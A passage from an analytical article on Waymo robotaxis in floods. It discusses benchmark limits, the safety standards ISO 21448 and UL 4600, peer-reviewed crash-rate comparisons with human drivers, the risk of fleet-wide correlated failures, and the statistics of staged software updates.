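The driving comparison matters most, because the flaws people can see may not be the ones that affect the car's decision. Even if the decisions matched in 100 out of 100 pairs, by the rule of three the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3%. Someone would also need to measure the real depths, which the Brisbane labels don't include. Waymo's announcement doesn't describe any comparison of generated water with real water.

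Simulators already model vehicles accurately. *Ozone* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that combines recorded traffic, crashes reconstructed from written reports, and digital copies of real roads. In a check on 500 vehicles, the average position error was below 15 cm. That is accurate enough for most traffic studies, but a 15 cm error in water depth would be half the proposed still-water limit for a small car.

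### Scores on rare scenes

Public benchmarks let researchers compare driving models on the same difficult scenes. Waymo released one in 2025, with 4,021 short recordings of situations that occur in less than 0.03% of everyday driving. The model receives images from eight cameras and outputs a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already given several possible paths for each scene a score out of 10, and the model's score depends on which of these its own path resembles and how closely. Poutine, the model that won Waymo's 2025 contest, scored 7.99.

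A model can average 7.99 and still fail badly in a few scenes. For example, it would get that average if it scored 8.03 on 99% of the scenes and 4 on the rest, which might include all the dangerous ones. The simulated car also never follows the proposed path, so the benchmark can't test whether one small error leads to a larger one. Five seconds is again too short to test how a car responds to rising water.

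Ozone includes a benchmark in which the car drives through a digital copy of a road and its actions change what happens next. Zheng and colleagues used Ozone to test automated driving on hazards created by the design of the road itself. This kind of test comes closer to real driving, but its results are only as realistic as the simulator. Yu and colleagues still see a critical gap in methods for verifying that reasoning-based driving systems are safe in real time.

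Once a rare scene appears in a public benchmark, developers can train for it. A benchmark could test how a model handles something new by withholding a whole category, for example by removing all standing water from the training data and then testing on floods. The most useful score would be how often the car slows down or asks for help when it cannot identify what is in front of it.

### What the safety standards ask for

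Two standards deal with hazards that a developer has not foreseen. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though no part has failed, as when the Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazards, then search for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo would find it hard to argue that the San Antonio flood was an unknown hazard, because its software already had a category for water that a car might not be able to cross.

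UL 4600 requires the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The developer has to maintain this argument after launch. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard requires safety performance indicators and feedback from the field, partly to catch rare events that nobody foresaw. An indicator is a measurement that can show a claim to be false before anyone is hurt. For example, if a company claimed that its cars enter water deeper than 15 cm less than once in ten million miles, Knudsen's ride might have produced three events in one afternoon that counted against the claim.

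Waymo says it has a safety case, whose main goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". For a passenger trapped in water, a convincing case would need to support at least these claims:

| Claim | How a company could test it |
|---|---|
| The car detects that it is standing in water and warns the passenger | Measured depths, in clear and muddy water, by day and night |
| A first-time passenger understands the warning | Trials with volunteers, including blind and sleeping ones |
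| A door or window opens without power | Trials at every depth up to the point where the car floats |
| The passenger can get out without a phone connection | The same trials with the network switched off |
| An agent who answers gives the right escape steps | Unannounced drills on a busy day |

A company can run enough of these tests to get a useful answer, since about 300 attempts with no failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a step fails less than once in 100 attempts. Testing the steps together is just as important, because if escape depends on four separate steps and each works 95% of the time, the passenger gets out in only 81% of cases.

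These tests would also help in floods whose cause the company didn't predict, because a passenger needs a warning and a way out whether the water comes from a storm, a burst main or a broken dam.

### The crash record beside the flood record

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes per mile than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Their crash rate was not statistically significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the 11 types of crash. Waymo's own later figures, for 271.3 million miles, show 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

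Human drivers crash more often late at night, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted for when and where the cars drove. Over 127 million miles, they found 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious or fatal ones than with human drivers. Researchers have also compared insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

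Independent researchers found a smaller but still large advantage. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall. *Rise of the machines* is a preprint, but it agrees with the peer-reviewed work on the direction and rough size of the benefit.

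None of these comparisons measures how well the cars cope with floods. They count crashes, so a passenger who gets stuck in water but is unhurt adds nothing to the injury total. Waymo's comparison uses annual figures for human mileage, which include driving on storm days when its own fleet was paused. Its percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If a passenger had drowned and Waymo had counted the death, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

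Failures in floods can be seen as a small flaw in a service that prevents many injuries. Human drivers also enter floodwater, and often die there. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that the key questions about such failures are how often they happen, how quickly the company fixes them and how the rate compares with that of human drivers. If a city banned robotaxis over a rare failure in floods and people went back to driving themselves, more of them would probably be hurt.

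Critics argue that a good average does not excuse an avoidable death. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point. One argument in *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares robotaxis to a new cancer drug, whose maker can't avoid the rules for trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Koopman (2024) also suggests that people judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. Many people drive into floods, but a driver who had just been helped out of a flooded car park would probably have avoided the next flooded road.

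The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Both readings can be right because they apply to different decisions. The crash record is a good reason to let the service operate in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the cars are safe in a storm. It also doesn't justify accepting a known fault in how the cars respond to water, since Waymo could fix that fault without giving up any of the benefit.

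Outsiders also have poor data for checking whether the advantage lasts. American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues say that reading each crash report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. A federal database of cars entering deep water, including cases where nobody was hurt, would give earlier warning than a count of injuries.

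### One program in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 100 cars approach flooded roads and each human driver has an independent 1% chance of misjudging the water. On average, one car drives in, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If all 100 cars instead run the same software, which misjudges one kind of flood in every hundred, the average number of errors is the same. But if a storm produces that kind of flood across the city, all 100 cars may drive in.

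Waymo estimated that all 3,791 systems in its flood recall had the defect. The school bus failures began with a software release, which could change the whole fleet's behaviour at once. Robotaxis with the same software don't respond identically, because their positions and camera views differ. Human errors are not completely independent either, since drivers sometimes follow one another into water. But a shared defect may leave many robotaxis needing help at the same time, and Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before their fleets go through one.

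Because the cars share software, the company can also correct all of them within days after one car meets a new kind of flood, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. However, a bad correction would reach every car just as fast.

A company can limit that risk by installing each update on a few cars first. If 5% of Waymo's fleet used a new version for a week, those cars would drive about 195,000 miles. If they had no failures of a given kind, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such failures at one per 65,000 miles. This trial would catch a fault that appears every day, but in a dry week it would include no floods, however many cars took part.
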